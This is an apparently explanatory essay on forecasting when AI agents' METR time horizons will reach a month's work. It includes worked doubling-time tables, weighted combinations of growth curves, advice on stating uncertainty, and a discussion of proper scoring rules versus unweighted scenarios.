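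Forecasts of a slowdown have been no more accurate so far. *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of it. However, a trend fitted over a longer period could hide a recent slowdown, and the prediction also covers 2027.

These results don't show that forecasts of AI progress are usually too low. The *AI 2027* team found that events were running slower than its scenario, and Naam considers benchmark-based forecasts far too high for real work at OpenAI. Cotra, the panel and METR's staff also forecast the same chart in the same year, so one burst of growth could make them all miss in the same direction. Their errors are therefore little more than a single observation, and raising every estimate for 2027 because of them would again read too much into one result.

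## What the cases share, and how to state a forecast's uncertainty

The forecasts for 2026 were too low mainly because agents improved faster than the long-run trend. Other forecasts and measurements have different weak points, and the table lists the largest one for each case.

| Case | What it estimates | Data | Method | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's forecast of 2025 | Date of a one-month 50% horizon | 12 models since 2019 | Straight line through the logarithms of the horizons | Growth rate: progress sped up in 2024 |
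| Claude Opus 4.6 | One model's 50% horizon | Passes and failures on 228 tasks | Logistic curve | Starting level: very few tasks of 16 hours or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Horizons at 80% and 99% success | Passes and failures on METR's tasks | Other points on the same curve | Starting level: too few tasks to test 99% |
| Moss's growth curves | Dates of one-month and 125-year horizons | TH1.1 results up to December 2025 | Four curves fitted to the same results | Curve's shape: all four fit about equally well |
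| AI Futures Project | Date when AI takes over coding, then research | Time horizons, later METR's findings at Anthropic | Model of AI speeding up AI research | Curve's shape: little data on how fast doublings shorten |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Delay if compute grows more slowly | Compute and horizons, 2019 to 2025 | Horizon growth proportional to compute growth | Events: which kind of compute runs short, and when |
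| Benchmark conversions | Horizon of a model METR hasn't measured | Scores on other benchmarks | Straight line from a general score to the horizon | Starting level: new training methods change the conversion |
| METR's TH2 | Growth in horizons and quality of judgement | Longer and more open-ended tasks | Tests of public models | Real work: few tasks that need judgement |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | Task length agents handle in daily research | Requests from OpenAI's staff | Success rates by estimated length | Real work: unclear whose working time the lengths describe |
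| Forecasts for 2026 | Best horizon at the end of the year | Latest measured model and past trend | Trend adjusted by judgement | Growth rate: the long-run trend was too slow |

The last column contains five kinds of error. A forecaster can be wrong about today's horizon. According to METR's January clarification, for example, it was unclear whether Claude Opus 4.5's true 50% horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A forecaster can also assume the wrong doubling time for a horizon that doubles steadily. If the doubling time itself keeps changing, the forecaster has chosen the wrong curve. A forecast that is right about a benchmark can still be wrong about real work. Finally, events such as a training pause or a chip shortage can interrupt a trend that the forecaster measured correctly.

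### When agents might finish a month's work

A single forecast can illustrate the size of these errors. The calculation here, which no forecaster has published, estimates when the best 50% horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours, starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon must double log₂(167/12), or 3.8, times, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. The table also shows results starting from each end of the measurement interval that Cotra reports.

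| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at four months each | Wait at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 h | 5.0 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 h | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 h | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |

Starting from 12 hours, the horizon reaches a month in January 2027, May 2027 or spring 2028, depending on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, uncertainty in the starting measurement alone puts the date anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027. The July date assumes a starting horizon of 66 hours. That now looks unlikely, because the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in September was only about a week, unless that figure is much too low.

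All these dates are for METR's tasks. At four months per doubling, Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark forecasts and OpenAI's real research tasks would take about 20 months to close, which moves the date from May 2027 to January 2029. But Naam's gap is for 80% success. For 50% success, the earlier calculation from OpenAI's success rates put the agents' horizon at 2.2 to 2.5 hours in October, about an eighteenth to a sixteenth of Astra's 40 hours. That gap would add 16 or 17 months instead of 20.

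Even agents with a short time horizon on real work can be valuable. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

A forecast that starts from GPT-6 Astra needs fewer doublings, only 2.1 to go from 40 hours to 167. Those take six months if each doubling takes 89 days, eight months if each takes four months, and 14 months if each takes seven. The forecast dates therefore range from March to November 2027, a spread of eight months instead of 15. A four-month doubling time still gives May 2027, because the horizon grew at almost exactly that rate between the two models.

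Faisal relays a round figure of about a working week, so a forecaster has to assume a measurement interval for it. METR's usual factor of two in each direction would give 20 to 80 hours, which would put a one-month horizon 4 to 12 months away if horizons double every four months. If the interval is as lopsided as the one for Opus 4.6, it runs from about 18 to 220 hours, and the best agent may already have a one-month horizon.

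### Which errors grow with distance

The next table shows how several errors change the time needed to reach a one-month horizon and a one-year horizon of 2,000 working hours. It again starts from a horizon of 12 hours and assumes that the horizon doubles every four months. Without any error, reaching the one-month horizon takes 15 months and reaching the one-year horizon takes 30.

| Error | Delay to a one-month horizon | Delay to a one-year horizon |
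|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon is really 6 hours | 4 months | 4 months |
| Doublings take five months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 2 months | 11 months |
| Real-work horizons are 33 times shorter but grow equally fast | 20 months | 20 months |
| Real-work horizons are 33 times shorter and double every five months | 29 months | 33 months |
| Progress stops for six months, then resumes at the old rate | 6 months | 6 months |

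An error in the starting level again causes a fixed delay, while the delay from a wrong growth rate increases with the distance of the forecast. The delay from choosing the wrong curve increases even faster. For example, the one-year horizon is about twice as many doublings away as the one-month horizon, but if each doubling takes longer than the last, its delay is five times as long.

The gap between benchmarks and real work is a fixed delay only if agents improve at the same rate on both, which Naam disputes. Events can also cause fixed or growing delays. A pause delays progress by roughly its own length, whereas a lasting shortage of compute lowers the growth rate and so delays later milestones more than earlier ones.

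A forecaster surprised by a new result therefore needs to consider whether the starting horizon or the doubling time was wrong. A forecaster who started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted 24 hours for September, well short of Astra's 40. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 20 hours, every later date should be about five months earlier. If horizons are instead doubling every four months, the one-month horizon arrives 11 months earlier and the one-year horizon 22 months earlier. A forecaster can't tell from Astra's result alone which correction is right, and so should probably move the distant dates earlier by an amount between the two.

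### Combining several growth curves

Forecasters who can't rule out all but one curve can give each a weight and average the probabilities. In the following example, the starting horizon is 40 hours in early September 2026. Its error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, about what the interval for Opus 4.6 implies. The probability that the horizon has reached 167 hours after T months is then:

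p = Φ(T/D − 2.06)

Here D is the doubling time in months, 2.06 is the number of doublings needed, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The weights are invented. The seven-month line represents a return to the older pace, which *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027.

| Growth from September 2026 | Weight | 167 hours by mid-2027 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
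|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 60% | 75% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Doubling every seven months | 30% | 26% | 58% | 97% |
| Levelling off after one more doubling | 10% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Weighted average | | 54% | 78% | 91% |

Levelling off still leaves a 14% chance of reaching 167 hours because Astra's true horizon may be well above 40.

The combined forecast gives a 10% chance that agents reach the target task length by December 2026, 50% by June 2027 and 90% by November 2028, with a 9% chance that they never do. The fast line alone would give 50% by April 2027 and 90% by September 2027. Including the slower curves delays the median by only two months but the 90% date by 14. Averaging the curves' dates wouldn't work, because the curve that levels off usually never reaches the target.

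The weights always involve some judgement, and stating them lets readers try their own. With equal weights, for instance, the chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 falls from 78% to 57%. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends two straight lines, one fitted to models since 2019 and one to models since 2023, so it doesn't allow for a trend that curves.

### Writing a forecast that others can check

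A forecast should name the kind of task, because task length means little without it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human working time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The forecast should also state the success rate, because the corrections METR tried for Opus 4.6 often shortened its 50% horizon but lengthened its 80% horizon. It needs the version of the task suite too, since the same model can have different horizons on TH1.0 and TH1.1.

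Errors in horizons are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a forecast should state its range as a factor. For example, 40 hours give or take a factor of two means 20 to 80 hours, and writing "40 hours plus or minus 20" instead would leave out everything above 60. Giving several quantiles, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points, also shows whether the forecaster thinks a surprise is more likely in one direction.

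Forecasters can avoid extrapolating to untested task lengths by fixing the length and forecasting the success rate. Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's predicted success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. Forecasters could similarly predict how often the best agent of December 2027 will complete a 16-hour task. METR already has tasks of about that length, so they wouldn't have to guess what a months-long horizon would mean. However, such a forecast stops being informative once agents succeed nearly every time.

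When a model reaches the limit of the suite, a forecast should treat its horizon as a lower bound. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's fitting rule and leaves out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours. This avoids treating an unreliable number as exact, but it also discards evidence. A horizon of at least 16 hours counts against a trend line that predicted nine hours and is compatible with one that predicted 30. Entering it as exactly 16 hours would wrongly flatten the trend. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They calculate the probability of survival beyond that date under each statistical model, and a forecaster can calculate the probability of a horizon above 16 hours under each trend line.

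A forecast should state its conditions separately. Suppose the 78% for the end of 2027 assumes no halt in development, and a six-month halt would reduce it to 54%, the figure for mid-2027. A forecaster who thinks such a halt has a 15% chance gets an overall probability of 0.85 × 78% + 0.15 × 54%, or about 74%. A reader who expects governments to intervene can change the 15% and keep the 78% and 54%.

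The forecaster also has to decide in advance which published number will settle the question. METR's chart is the obvious choice, but METR says it may measure a model late or skip it. The rules should include a deadline, a fallback and a policy on corrections. If someone had asked in February 2026 whether Opus 4.6's 50% horizon exceeded 13 hours, the answer would have been yes under METR's first estimate of about 14.5 hours but no under the corrected estimate of 12 hours, published in March.

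A log of changes shows why a forecast moved. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that very fast progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Horizons had instead doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. A useful log would also separate changes due to new models from changes due to new measurements. A forecaster who shortened the doubling time in January 2026, when METR introduced TH1.1, was partly reacting to a different set of tasks.

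The main statement of the combined forecast above could be one sentence: "The best public model's 50% horizon on TH2 will reach 167 hours by December 2026 (10%), June 2027 (50%) or November 2028 (90%), if no halt lasts six months." The weights, settlement rules and log can go underneath. The range has to be wider if METR's published number settles the question.

### Scoring honest uncertainty

Some natural scoring rules aren't proper, because they don't reward honest probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes four possible periods have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, and earns points equal to the probability reported for the period that turns out to be right. If those beliefs are accurate, reporting them honestly earns an average of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.1², or about 0.35 points. Claiming certainty about the first period earns an average of 0.5, so the forecaster scores better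 by exaggerating.

The logarithmic score removes that incentive. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, the same penalty METR uses to fit its curves. The table shows this penalty for an overconfident forecast and a well-spread one.

| When the horizon reaches 167 hours | Overconfident forecast | Penalty | Well-spread forecast | Penalty |
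|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027 | 90% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Second half of 2027 | 8% | 2.53 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 2028 | 1% | 4.61 | 15% | 1.90 |
| Later or never | 1% | 4.61 | 10% | 2.30 |

If the well-spread probabilities are right, that forecast has an average penalty of 1.21, and the overconfident one has 1.84. The overconfident forecaster still gets the lower penalty half the time, when the horizon reaches a month by mid-2027, so a single outcome is a poor guide to who is better at forecasting. Over many similar questions, the overconfident forecaster does better only if the outcome falls in the earliest period more than about 76% of the time. The penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecaster gave it zero probability, which is a good reason never to rule out a plateau completely.

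Nguyen and Fithian compare predictions of whether an agent will pass a task using a family of simpler scores, each with its own threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a method that predicts a higher chance of success gets a penalty of 0.8 if the agent fails, and a method that predicts a lower chance gets a penalty of 0.2 if the agent succeeds. Predicting above 80% gives the lower expected penalty only when the true chance of success is above 80%, so the score rewards honest predictions.

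Every proper score for a pass-or-fail outcome is a weighted mixture of these threshold scores, and the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. A method that scores best at every threshold therefore scores best under any proper score. One of Nguyen and Fithian's methods came close to scoring best at every threshold above 40%. When different methods score best at different thresholds, someone who cares about 80% horizons should give more weight to thresholds near 80%.

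Related questions also need less weight, as similar tasks do in METR's curve-fitting. A single burst of growth could make ten forecasts about METR's chart in 2027 all correct.

### Probabilities or scenarios

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes possible futures as scenarios instead of giving quantiles. In a set of scenarios, progress might level off, continue at its present pace or speed up, with no probability assigned to each.

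The case for scenarios is that precise probabilities suggest knowledge nobody has. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* says that forecasts have filled the debate about AI timelines with "widely shared yet largely unwarranted confidence". It likens predicting transformative AI from METR's simple tasks to predicting a moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. The 78% in the combined forecast is open to this objection because it looks like a measurement but falls to 57% with different weights. Scenarios can also describe what agents do, such as running a month-long project unsupervised. That partly avoids the problem Lewis raises in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no scale of AI capability has equal steps.

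But scenarios without probabilities are hard to prove wrong, because almost any outcome matches one of them. Readers also have to guess how likely each scenario is. One reader may treat three scenarios as equally likely, and another may assume that the middle one is the forecast. Bengio and colleagues went a little further in October 2025, writing that recent advances suggest AI capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau. That could mean a probability of 55% or 95%, and a government might prepare very differently for the two.

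Anthropic faces a decision of this kind. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to make its AI harder to steal, and to monitor all of its own AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's range for the company's overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values below and above that twofold threshold. Anthropic can't judge how urgently to act from the range alone, but it could from a rough probability. If being unprepared would be ten times as bad as preparing too early, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of crossing the threshold exceeds 10%, so the decision would be the same at 40% as at 70%.

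The objection is therefore a stronger argument against false precision than against probabilities. A forecaster can say "roughly 60 to 80%" and explain which assumptions would change the number. Quantiles are most useful for a one-month horizon, because it is close to the tasks METR has tested and results should start to show which forecasts were right within a year or two. Scenarios with rough weights work better for horizons of many years, where the plausible curves give dates from 2028 to never. The weights show readers which scenarios the forecaster takes seriously.
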